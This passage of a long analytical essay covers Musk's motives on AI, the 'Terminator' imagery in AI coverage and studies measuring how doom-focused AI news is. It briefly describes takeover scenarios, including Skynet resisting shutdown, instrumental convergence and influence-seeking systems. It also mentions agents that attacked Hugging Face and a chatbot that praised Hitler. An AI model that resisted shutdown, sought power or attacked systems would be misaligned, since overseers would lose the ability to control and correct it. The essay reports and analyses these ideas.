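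Gizmodo's article argues that everything Musk says "needs to be understood as the work of a salesman". This explains why he promised so many robots at Davos while production was slow, and why he wanted his competitors to pause in 2023. It explains much less about 2014, when he had a stake in Vicarious but no chatbot or humanoid robot to sell, and a speech about demons was an odd way to promote an artificial brain. One could extend to Musk what Andrew Ng says about some entrepreneurs, that their frightening talk is also marketing, but if cheerful and frightening remarks both count as sales talk, nothing Musk could say would count against the theory. Even if he is selling something, he may be sincere, since salesmen sometimes believe in what they sell.

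The remaining possibility is that Musk thinks nobody can stop AI and wants to influence how it turns out. This fits his investments in 2014, the founding of OpenAI and xAI, and his speech to Cursor's staff. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes a December 2026 interview in which he said he wanted to "imbue AI with those values", meaning American ones such as freedom of thought, and that this "will make a difference".

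It also suggests an answer to Landymore's question. If Musk thinks uncontrollable AI is inevitable but puts the chance of annihilation at only 10–20%, he must believe that most uncontrollable AIs would let people live. An AI's goals and who trained it would then matter a great deal, just as most parents think upbringing matters even though they can't control their adult children.

Whether it was wise to join the race is another matter. Suppose that the risk of annihilation is 20% if another company builds the decisive system and 10% if Musk's does, and that his company has a one-in-four chance of getting there first. (All these figures are invented.) His entry then lowers the overall risk to

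0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%.

But one more well-funded competitor may push the others to hurry. If that raises their risk from 20% to 24%, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, and the world would have been safer without Musk. The break-even point is a rise of about 3.3 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that his system would be the safer one. Landymore disputes this, recalling that Musk's chatbot Grok has called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler.

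Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics whom Rogelberg quotes, objects more broadly that technology leaders often see only two possible futures, limitless prosperity and collapse, and that this belief serves to justify "technological escalation at any cost". On her account, Musk's hopes and fears both push him to build more.

The idea that Musk wants to steer a technology he considers unstoppable explains more of the record than the other three, but it doesn't easily explain his calls for restraint. In 2014 he wanted oversight to keep people from doing something foolish, which assumes they could still avoid it. In 2023 he signed a letter asking companies to stop, if only for six months. He may have changed his mind once it became clear that nobody would stop. But the account that he told staff uncontrollable AI is inevitable is second-hand and dates from August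 2026, so it is weak evidence of what he believed when he signed the letter.

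## The killer robot picture and what it does to readers

Elon Musk has cited *The Terminator* in his warnings since 2014, but many other people who warn about AI wish everyone would stop bringing it up. In the film, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war against humanity and then hunts the survivors with metal robots that can pass for human. News outlets have used stills of those robots to illustrate stories about weapons that choose their own targets and stories about software that might one day escape human control, though the two subjects are quite different.

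### Two letters about weapons

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

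The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within years and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that armed quadcopters, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so any major military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They also wrote that AI could benefit humanity in many ways, and feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash that would deprive people of those benefits. ITIF made much the same complaint about public fear when it gave its Luddite Award the following winter.

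In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk, Demis Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. A group of government experts was due to meet on the subject that week, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. In Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders compare the weapons to Pandora's box and ask governments to "find a way to protect us all", but never use the word "ban". The headline of the press release, Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), mentions both a ban and killer robots. Fortune (2017) noticed that the letter was more cautious, but also put "killer robots" in its opening sentence.

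Neither letter mentions a machine that turns on its owner. The founders came closest when they warned about hacked weapons, but a person does the hacking. An armed quadcopter can be most dangerous when it does exactly what its owner wants, whereas people who warn about superintelligence fear a system that does what nobody wanted, which it could do from a data centre, without a body. Musk and Russell signed warnings on both subjects, which probably made it easier for journalists to treat the two as one subject.

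### How both subjects got the same picture

The killer robot picture is older than the letters. In Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes how the press covered a May 2014 UN meeting on autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal used a still from *RoboCop*, Reuters used one from *The Terminator*, and a few others used Cylons, the robots from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. According to Carpenter, journalists were already making such references in 2007, six years before anyone launched a campaign against the weapons.

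Campaigners had tried to avoid the association. When worried scientists first asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they expected people to dismiss the subject as science fiction. In 2013 they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and deliberately took the nickname. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained this as turning an insult into armour. The campaigners also adopted a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham and said in their first press release that they were not talking about the Terminator. Carpenter points out that editors normally choose the headlines and pictures, and that some authors were dismayed to see their articles illustrated with Hollywood images.

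Writers on superintelligence had the same complaint. According to skluug's blog post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. In December 2023, Sam Altman recalled that when OpenAI started, "every article about us used the same Terminator photo" (Reason, 2024).

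### What the film gets wrong and what it gets right

People who dislike the comparison often object that it makes AI seem malicious. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that films in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. But skluug points out that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. In the first film, it concludes that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it defends itself. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from getting in its way. The complaint fits still images from the films better than it fits the plot, because a metal skull with glowing red eyes does look malicious.

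Skynet turns on its operators after it "becomes self-aware". Neither of the real worries requires consciousness, and people who worry about armed quadcopters don't think the machines are conscious.

The humanoid body is probably the most misleading part of the picture. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no bodies, and the weapons in the 2015 letter look like toys. The body also gives sceptics an easy reply. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias criticises a BBC article for reassuring readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He thinks this is beside the point, because Skynet does its damage with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire.

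The sudden revolt is harder to judge. Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one morning, and the war follows almost immediately. Autonomous weapons need not revolt, and people who warn about superintelligence disagree about how sudden a revolt would be. Skluug thinks the film is fairly faithful to the scenario that Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky have described, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger humanity. The researcher Paul Christiano has described a different catastrophe, in which people come to rely on many AI systems that seek influence, including over the military, and society breaks down when the systems fail.

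*Terminator* is also too hopeful in giving the human resistance a fair chance of winning. Skluug thinks that anyone who expects superintelligence should therefore call the danger "worse than Terminator". Bengio makes a more technical objection in BBC News' *Why Terminator*. He says the films don't match researchers' understanding of how people build AI now or will build it in the foreseeable future.

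Defenders of the comparison think it still holds in two respects, since people may build machines more powerful than themselves and those machines may not share their goals. Skluug considers it dishonest to deny the resemblance because the film sounds silly. Denying it may also be a poor tactic, because if a researcher says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity, the audience will wonder what they have misunderstood. Yglesias adds that the series is realistic about politics. The heroine tries to prevent the war by blowing up the company developing Skynet, but this only delays it. He thinks the same would happen in reality, since the American military won't stop its research while Russia and China continue theirs.

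These are good arguments for the plot, but newspapers print pictures of the android because they can't photograph Skynet. Yglesias himself says that the risk in the films comes from Skynet, which acts offscreen, and has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger. He accepts that a listener who pictures a strong man in a leather jacket with a shotgun will think Yglesias is an idiot.

The film's plot may also explain why both subjects ended up with the same picture. Skynet can start its war because the military has removed human decisions from strategic defence, and the people who signed the weapons letters wanted to keep humans in charge of such decisions. Nobody can then switch Skynet off, which is the other worry. People who remember this as one story might understandably think that the warnings are about one thing.

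### How often newspapers show robots

Altman and Yudkowsky were exaggerating, at least judging by German newspapers. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 images from six national papers and magazines, including *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The images came from articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

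The 150 images from 2019 contained 219 objects and the 668 later images contained 1,009, since one image could contain several. People made up 44% of the objects in 2019 and 45% later, and were usually the protagonists of the article. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%. The later images contained 67 robots, so at most about one image in ten had a robot in it, compared with at most about one in four in 2019.

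In the later images, 97% of the robots looked human, though the researchers did not record whether they looked threatening. Although robots became rarer in the German articles, the share of images that presented risks, either in the picture itself or in the caption and headlines, rose from 26% to 39%.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found no striking mismatch between pictures and articles. Robots appeared most often with reinforcement learning, a training method that engineers use in robotics, and made up only 8% of the objects illustrating generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But the papers wrote far more about generative AI. Multiplying the percentages out gives about 37 robots for generative AI and 3 for reinforcement learning. Roughly half of the later robots therefore illustrated articles about software such as ChatGPT. (The count is approximate because some articles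 covered several kinds of AI.)

These are also the newspapers one would expect to be most careful. The researchers left out tabloids, where they had found few illustrated articles about AI, and their search would have missed a report on a weapons treaty if its headline mentioned killer robots but not AI. We can therefore learn little from the figures about how newspapers illustrate autonomous weapons, the subject on which Carpenter found images of the Terminator.

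Other counts give mixed results. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues describe a 2019 conference paper by Kong, who found people in 72% of the AI images in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*. Images that showed AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot. For *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used software to group news images from the website AITopics. They found that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues consider this result difficult to assess because the paper does not name all the news outlets or explain the automated sorting in detail.

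Search engines show AI as human-like much more often than newspapers do. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI on web* (Makhortykh, 2021) found that on most engines, fewer than 10% of the images showed AI as anything other than human-like. All of Google's top ten were human-like. Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, was the only exception. "Human-like" includes drawings of brains, so the results were not all robots. Still, the difference between search engines and newspapers may explain why the robot picture seems to be everywhere. A newspaper that has interviewed a scientist can print her photograph, but anyone who searches for "AI" to find an illustration will mostly see brains and androids.

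### Campaigns for better pictures

Several groups want editors to stop using these images. Better Images of AI, a non-profit in London, commissions artists to make alternatives that anyone can use for free. AI Myths, a project by the researcher Daniel Leufer, collects bad examples. Its *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* includes a picture of R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, on an article about small and medium-sized businesses.

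The campaigners argue that pictures of robots hide the humans responsible for AI and make people expect too much of it. An Oxford researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots* says that the usual images depict a future instead of the AI already on people's phones. The researcher would expect the workers in Kenya who label the data to produce quite different pictures. This criticism fits well with Timnit Gebru's objection to talk of machine gods, and someone who thinks AI will never escape human control could also accept it.

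Teemu Roos, a professor at the University of Helsinki, tells journalists not to use Terminator images if they ever want to interview him again, according to the university's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*. He suggests treating AI like the economy, which is also abstract, and choosing a picture that suits the content of the article and the people it affects.

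His rule works for most news about AI, including autonomous weapons, where an editor can print a photograph of a drone. It is less helpful for superintelligence, which nobody has built. A photograph of a data centre or of the scientist giving the warning would avoid the android, but would not show readers what the scientist fears.

### Whether the picture frightens people

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested both words and pictures on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither.

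The researchers also assigned the pictures at random. One group saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another saw two mildly humanlike household robots. A third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a robot villain from a superhero film. The rest saw no picture. Participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

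The average score was 2.59 with the hopeful sentence, 2.41 with the frightening one, 2.55 with both and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small.

The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening sentence and saw the film villains. These two groups differed in both text and picture, so we can't attribute the whole gap of about half a point to the pictures. With 16 groups of about 120 people each, chance alone would also produce a gap of roughly 0.3 between the highest and the lowest. Still, the extremes occurred where text and picture matched, as one would expect, and the test for an interaction between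 the two was statistically significant (P = 0.01).

The experiment suggests that a picture of the Terminator has little effect on someone who reads nothing alarming alongside it. It doesn't show that pictures don't matter, because newspapers tend to print a Terminator with an article about danger, so the combination of picture and alarming text is probably more realistic. The participants also saw the pictures only once, more than two years before ChatGPT, and answered immediately.

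In a national survey in the United States in May 2013, Carpenter found that Americans disliked autonomous weapons equally whether the questions mentioned "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons", and whether or not they had seen *The Terminator*. Support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether the question used the words "Killer Robots" either. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, later quoted Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on these weapons, wondering whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

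In a later experiment, which they summarise in Good Authority, she and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they had the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the words "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

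However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition further. Fans may differ from other people in many ways, so their greater opposition doesn't prove that films caused it. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the researchers chose at random who received it. They conclude that films matter to a small group of enthusiasts, and that most Americans fear the weapons because the weapons are frightening. People who explained their opposition rarely mentioned science fiction.

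Opinion on these weapons can change for other reasons. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that public support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. But none of this quite answers Scharre, because even Americans who have never watched *The Terminator* know roughly what a Terminator is, and surveys can't show what they would think if Cameron had never made the film.

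### Whether it makes warnings easy to dismiss

Piper complained that the films make people find warnings about AI ridiculous, because they think of robots with guns and a lone time traveller. This is different from claiming that the picture frightens people, and in an experiment the two effects could cancel out. If a Terminator makes some readers want less AI and others dismiss the whole subject as silly, average support for AI may not change.

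None of the experiments above tested Piper's claim. Bingaman and colleagues asked people whether they supported AI, and Carpenter and Young asked about weapons, but none of them asked whether a warning seemed credible. Someone who had dismissed the warning could have reported the same support for AI as someone who had never thought about it.

The limited evidence comes from people in the debate. Carpenter reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor of the 2014 UN meeting. The speakers who brought up science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to portray their opponents' case as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view. Project Ploughshares' *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons* says that people often use the Terminator scenario to dismiss questions about human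 control, such as how far a soldier relies on computer-selected data. Marc Andreessen does something similar when he lists *Terminator* among the retellings of an old myth.

The fact that people use an argument doesn't show that it persuades anyone. The campaign's history is better evidence. The disarmament groups turned the scientists away because they feared looking ridiculous, which probably delayed the campaign by years. But they were guessing how the public would react, and once they launched under a name that sounded like science fiction, the issue reached the UN within about a year.

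Some powerful people take the killer robot picture seriously. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about machines that can kill and whose reasoning nobody can follow, according to Reynolds (2023). Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". For Work, the picture was a reason to worry about falling behind in the kind of arms race that the researchers who signed the 2015 letter wanted to prevent. Reynolds fears that such talk makes faster military development look like the way to safety, while people overlook the more mundane software that already helps to analyse intelligence and choose targets.

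Even if the picture makes warnings less credible, it might draw enough extra readers to be worth using. Skluug recalls the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how two films about asteroids, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, coincided with political support for tracking real ones. In a made-up example, 100 people read an article with a photograph of a scientist, and 40 of them take its warning seriously. With a picture of a Terminator, the article attracts 200 readers, and a quarter of them, or 50, take the warning seriously. But the other 150 may be harder to reach the next time.

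Researchers could test the picture's effect directly and fairly cheaply. They could give everyone the same article about a warning, vary only the picture, and ask how credible the warning was. They could also ask what the article was about, to see how many readers of an article about a drone remembered it as being about a robot uprising.

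## Whether news coverage of AI leans towards doom

Jensen Huang has complained that 90% of the messages about AI are about the end of the world, and he wants people to hear more about progress. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also think extinction gets too much attention, but they want people to hear more about wrongful arrests and underpaid workers. Researchers who have counted newspaper coverage of AI found that the share about the end of the world is far below 90%.

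Coverage could lean towards doom in its topics or in its tone, which is how good or bad an article makes AI look. A newspaper could publish negative articles about AI for years without mentioning extinction. For example, an article about a chatbot that gives wrong tax advice has a negative tone but isn't about extinction. If Huang assures an audience that AI won't destroy humanity, an article about his remarks is about extinction, though its tone may be cheerful.

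### Newspapers before ChatGPT

The best-known early count, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers 30 years of articles in a single newspaper, The New York Times. Fast and Horvitz paid people online to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI, according to Microsoft's page of the same title. They found that the discussion had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. In the later years the newspaper wrote more about loss of control, ethics and harm to jobs, but also more about hopes for health care and education.

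The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI also more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016, Fast wrote in a HackerNoon post of the same title. A regular reader would have seen far more articles expressing worry about AI in 2016 than in 2009, even if they made up the same fraction of AI coverage in both years.

Garvey and Maskal looked beyond one newspaper and used sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as positive, neutral or negative, to test the claim that the news media are negative about AI. Their results did not support the claim, according to the summary of earlier research in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021).

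*Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a 2020 study, found that articles about AI that detects disease were mostly positive, and that very few discussed ethical, legal or social problems. The coverage was far more positive than that of AI in general.

These results describe past coverage, but they matter for the older complaints. When ITIF gave "alarmists" its Luddite Award in January 2016, AI coverage in the most prominent newspaper in the United States was mostly hopeful.

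### The change after 2022

Coverage seems to have become more negative after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues documented growing negativity, and Ittefaq and colleagues, who compared 12 countries, found that North American news was more negative than news elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) reports both findings in its review of earlier work. The German newspaper images discussed earlier also became more negative.

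*The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on why people are cautious about using AI, gives more detail on what is probably the same comparison of countries. Most headlines about AI were neutral, but more were negative than positive. News outlets in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, were negative about 24% of the time and wrote less about innovation than outlets in the Global South.

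A much smaller study, *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found less gloom. Researchers assessed 40 news articles from several countries, including Belgium and Italy. They judged the sentiment mainly positive or neutral in 34 and the tone of voice pessimistic or mainly pessimistic in 5. With so few articles, a handful of different choices could have changed the result considerably.

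### The morals of 8,924 articles

Piper and Pearman, of McGill University, asked whether North American newspapers are gloomy about AI in particular or about most things. They searched 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024. The North American ones were The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail.

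The search terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence" produced 48,201 articles, many of which barely mentioned the subject. Piper and Pearman therefore used a language model to list three central topics for each article, and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among those topics. They also drew 1,000 of the rejected articles at random from each region, for a comparison group of 4,000.

Piper and Pearman then used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate every article's sentiment, state its moral in one sentence and reduce the moral to two or three keywords. They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety", "ethics", "privacy" or "trust". People who checked a sample found the keywords at least moderately relevant in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 82% for Gemini.

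Coverage of AI was not more negative than the comparison articles in any region. In North America, an article about AI had a 33.1% chance of a negative rating, compared with 40.8% for a comparison article. The chances were lower in the other regions, at 12.8% to 14.7% for articles about AI and 14.9% to 24.5% for comparison articles.

We can also estimate the shares of neutral and positive articles from the coefficients that Piper and Pearman publish. In North America, about 42% of AI articles were neutral and 25% positive, so negative articles outnumbered positive ones but were still a minority. The comparison articles there were about 31% neutral and 29% positive. The AI articles were less negative than the comparison articles because more of them were neutral; they were no more likely to be positive. In each of the other regions, more than half of AI articles were positive.

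North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman took sentiment into account, the gap fell to 5.0 points. The table shows roughly how this adjustment works, using figures calculated from their coefficients.

| Sentiment of the AI article | Chance of a cautionary moral in North America | Share of articles in North America | Share of articles elsewhere |
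|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 73% | 33% | 14% |
| Neutral | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Positive | 35% | 25% | 56% |

With North America's own mix of sentiment, the overall chance of a cautionary moral is

0.33 × 73% + 0.42 × 60% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 58%.

Now suppose that North American newspapers had the same mix of sentiment as newspapers elsewhere, but that negative, neutral and positive articles each had the same chance of a cautionary moral as before. The result would be

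0.14 × 73% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.56 × 35% ≈ 48%.

The actual figure for the other regions is about 43%. So about 10 of the 15 points are associated with North America's gloomier mix of articles, and 5 points remain when comparing articles of similar sentiment. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn. It comes from China and India, because after the adjustment the Middle Eastern newspapers were about as cautionary as the North American ones.

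Piper and Pearman conclude that the cautionary stories belong to a broader pattern of negativity in North American news. Adjusting for sentiment can't establish this on its own. Suppose an editor is worried about AI and prints many articles about voice-cloning fraud. That worry will give the articles both a negative sentiment and a cautionary moral. Comparing only articles of similar sentiment then removes much of the worry we were trying to measure. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 would look the same whether the editor was gloomy about everything or only about AI.

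The comparison articles are better evidence, since they show whether the same newspapers are negative about other subjects. But they are an odd sample, because every one contained a search term. Some mentioned AI in passing, and others, such as articles about Air India, matched by accident.

The sentiment question is also ambiguous. Both versions that Piper and Pearman print ask how the story represents AI, and it is unclear how a language model answers that for an article about an airline. If the models rated the article's general mood, the 40.8% supports the idea that North American newspapers are negative about most things. If they rated the passing mentions of AI, the figure might mean that these newspapers are even more negative about AI when it isn't the main subject, which would support the opposite conclusion.

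The study also can't show which region's coverage is fair. The most positive coverage may not be the most accurate, and one of the two Chinese sources, China Daily, is a state newspaper. North American reporters may have had more failures and lawsuits to write about, since many of the largest AI companies are American.

Cautionary morals have little to do with doom. By the figures in the table, 35% of positive articles in North America had one. An article about a useful medical program, for example, might advise doctors to use it responsibly. The words that most distinguished North American morals included "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which sound more like Timnit Gebru's complaints than Eliezer Yudkowsky's. North American coverage was most negative about politics and also negative about media, entertainment and law, but it was generally more positive about health care,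 finance, retail and computer chips. If fear of extinction were the main reason for the negative tone, we would not expect the tone to vary so much by industry.

### How many articles mention extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* offers the most direct count of topics. In North America, existential risks accounted for 6.7% of the articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI. This is not their share of all AI coverage, because the count excludes articles that reported no negative effects.

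Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 16,312 of them, or 38%, and sorted the effects into categories. One article could fall into several categories. Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, and environmental risks in 1.86%.

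As a share of all the AI articles, existential risks therefore come to

0.0724 × 16,312 ÷ 42,853 ≈ 2.8%,

or about one article in 36. Even that includes more than extinction, because the category also covers loss of control and AI systems that work against human interests.

This is far below Huang's 90%. He was talking about messages in general, probably including podcasts, speeches and social media, and he may not have meant the number literally. But if most of what people hear about AI is about the end of the world, they aren't hearing it from newspapers, or at least weren't up to 2024.

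The instructions to GPT-4o for this count mistakenly defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone had copied the wording from another category. The mistake seems to have had little effect, since the model still found 95% of the existential effects in a set of 1,060 effects that the researchers had labelled themselves. However, a quarter of the effects it labelled existential belonged in other categories, so the true share is probably somewhat below 2.8%. The researchers also could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are largely missing.

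Across regions, too, more negative coverage does not necessarily focus more on existential risks. Piper and Pearman found North American coverage by far the most negative of their four regions, but its share of existential risks is slightly below the worldwide figure. In European coverage, which they did not study, the share was 9.0%.

A small share can still amount to a lot of articles. Suppose a hypothetical newspaper publishes 200 articles about AI in one year and 2,000 a few years later, and 3% of them mention extinction each time. The number that mention extinction would rise from 6 a year to 60, or more than one a week. Readers could reasonably say that the newspaper had begun to write about extinction all the time, even though 97% of its AI articles still didn't mention it.

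These counts also give every article the same weight. A front-page interview with a scientist who fears human extinction counts as much as a short item about a new chatbot, although far more people will read and remember the interview.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

In coverage up to 2024, right-leaning outlets that wrote about AI's negative effects mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones did, even though Donald Trump calls AI doomerism a hoax. In the worldwide sample, 9.1% of articles about negative effects in right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks, compared with 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote less about the environment, at 0.7% compared with 2.4%.

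Some of the more striking figures come from tiny samples. In Australia and New Zealand, existential risks appeared in 23.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, which is the figure that three articles out of 13 would give. The researchers say such outlets were only marginally present in their sample from the region.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets. They took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The articles came from the same database and period as the worldwide sample, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. The table shows how often articles about negative effects mentioned three kinds of risk.

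| Kind of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often described different harms within the same category of risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported, for instance, that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested because a facial recognition program had wrongly identified her. On misuse, right-leaning outlets feared that governments would use AI to push left-wing views, while left-leaning ones feared that it would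 spread far-right conspiracy theories.

Allaham and colleagues had no separate category for extinction. The closest one covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and it appeared in 20% of the American articles about negative effects. In left-leaning outlets, these articles described unreliable products, such as a chatbot with easily broken safeguards. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. The category total therefore combines articles about faulty products with articles about extinction.

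These differences suggest that a reader's impression of the coverage depends partly on which newspaper they read. But even in right-leaning outlets, few of the articles about harm were about extinction.

### Social media, and coverage since 2024

Some of the doom that people remember may come from social media. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They found that newspapers wrote relatively more about products and components, such as smart home devices, and Twitter users relatively more about social issues.

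In the published selection of topics, "Existential Risk" and "Killer Robots" come from Twitter. The words most closely associated with "Existential Risk" include "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The newspaper topics include "Dystopia", whose words are mostly about science fiction, and "X-risk Campaigns" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). "X-risk Campaigns" combines "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons", so newspaper articles may blur those two subjects in their text as well as in their pictures. The list is only a selection and doesn't give each topic's share, so we can't tell from it how much more often Twitter users wrote about extinction.

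All the large counts also predate the events that made the subject prominent. Piper and Pearman stopped collecting articles in September 2024, and Allaham and colleagues stopped in October. Since then, agents have attacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Dario Amodei has called for a slower pace. Newspapers reported all of this, so loss of control probably makes up a larger share of coverage in autumn 2026 than in 2024. The tone could have moved in either direction, because companies have also announced scientific results and rising revenues.

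Anyone who repeats the counts for 2026 will have to decide how to classify articles about the attack on Hugging Face. They could count as coverage of cybersecurity, a faulty product or loss of control. If researchers put them all under existential risk, the share of news coverage counted as doom will rise sharply, even if hardly any of them mention extinction.

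## Why a warning is heard as pessimism

Suppose a researcher named Nadia tells a journalist, "AI could help us cure most cancers within twenty years. There's perhaps a one-in-ten chance that we lose control of it first, and we can make that chance much smaller if we start now." A week later, a man who has seen only the headline tells a friend that Nadia is one of those AI pessimists.

Nadia and the man are invented, but people who warn about AI often complain of this treatment. She expects enormous benefits, thinks humanity will probably stay in control, and believes that effort can improve the odds. Several things could have happened between her statement and his. An editor may have kept what she said about the danger and cut what she said about the cure. The reader may have assumed that anything so dangerous can't do much good, or disliked her for bringing bad news. Somebody may also have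 called her a "doomer", which made her estimate sound like a character trait. Psychologists have studied each of these effects, mostly on topics other than AI.

### Headlines and clicks

Newsrooms have long given the most prominent coverage to events that are negative, large and unexpected, according to the review *Manufacturing Pessimism*. Losing control of AI would be all three, while a cure for most cancers would be only large and unexpected. An editor choosing between the two halves of Nadia's statement might therefore choose the danger.

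Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, measured how negative wording in headlines affects clicks. Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait, used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. The researchers analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering almost 54,000 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

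Every test compared headlines for the same story, so the result reflects wording and not how bad the events were. Nadia's editor faces a similar choice. But the effect is small. Of 100,000 people who saw an average headline, about 1,390 clicked on it, and one more negative word would have added about 32.

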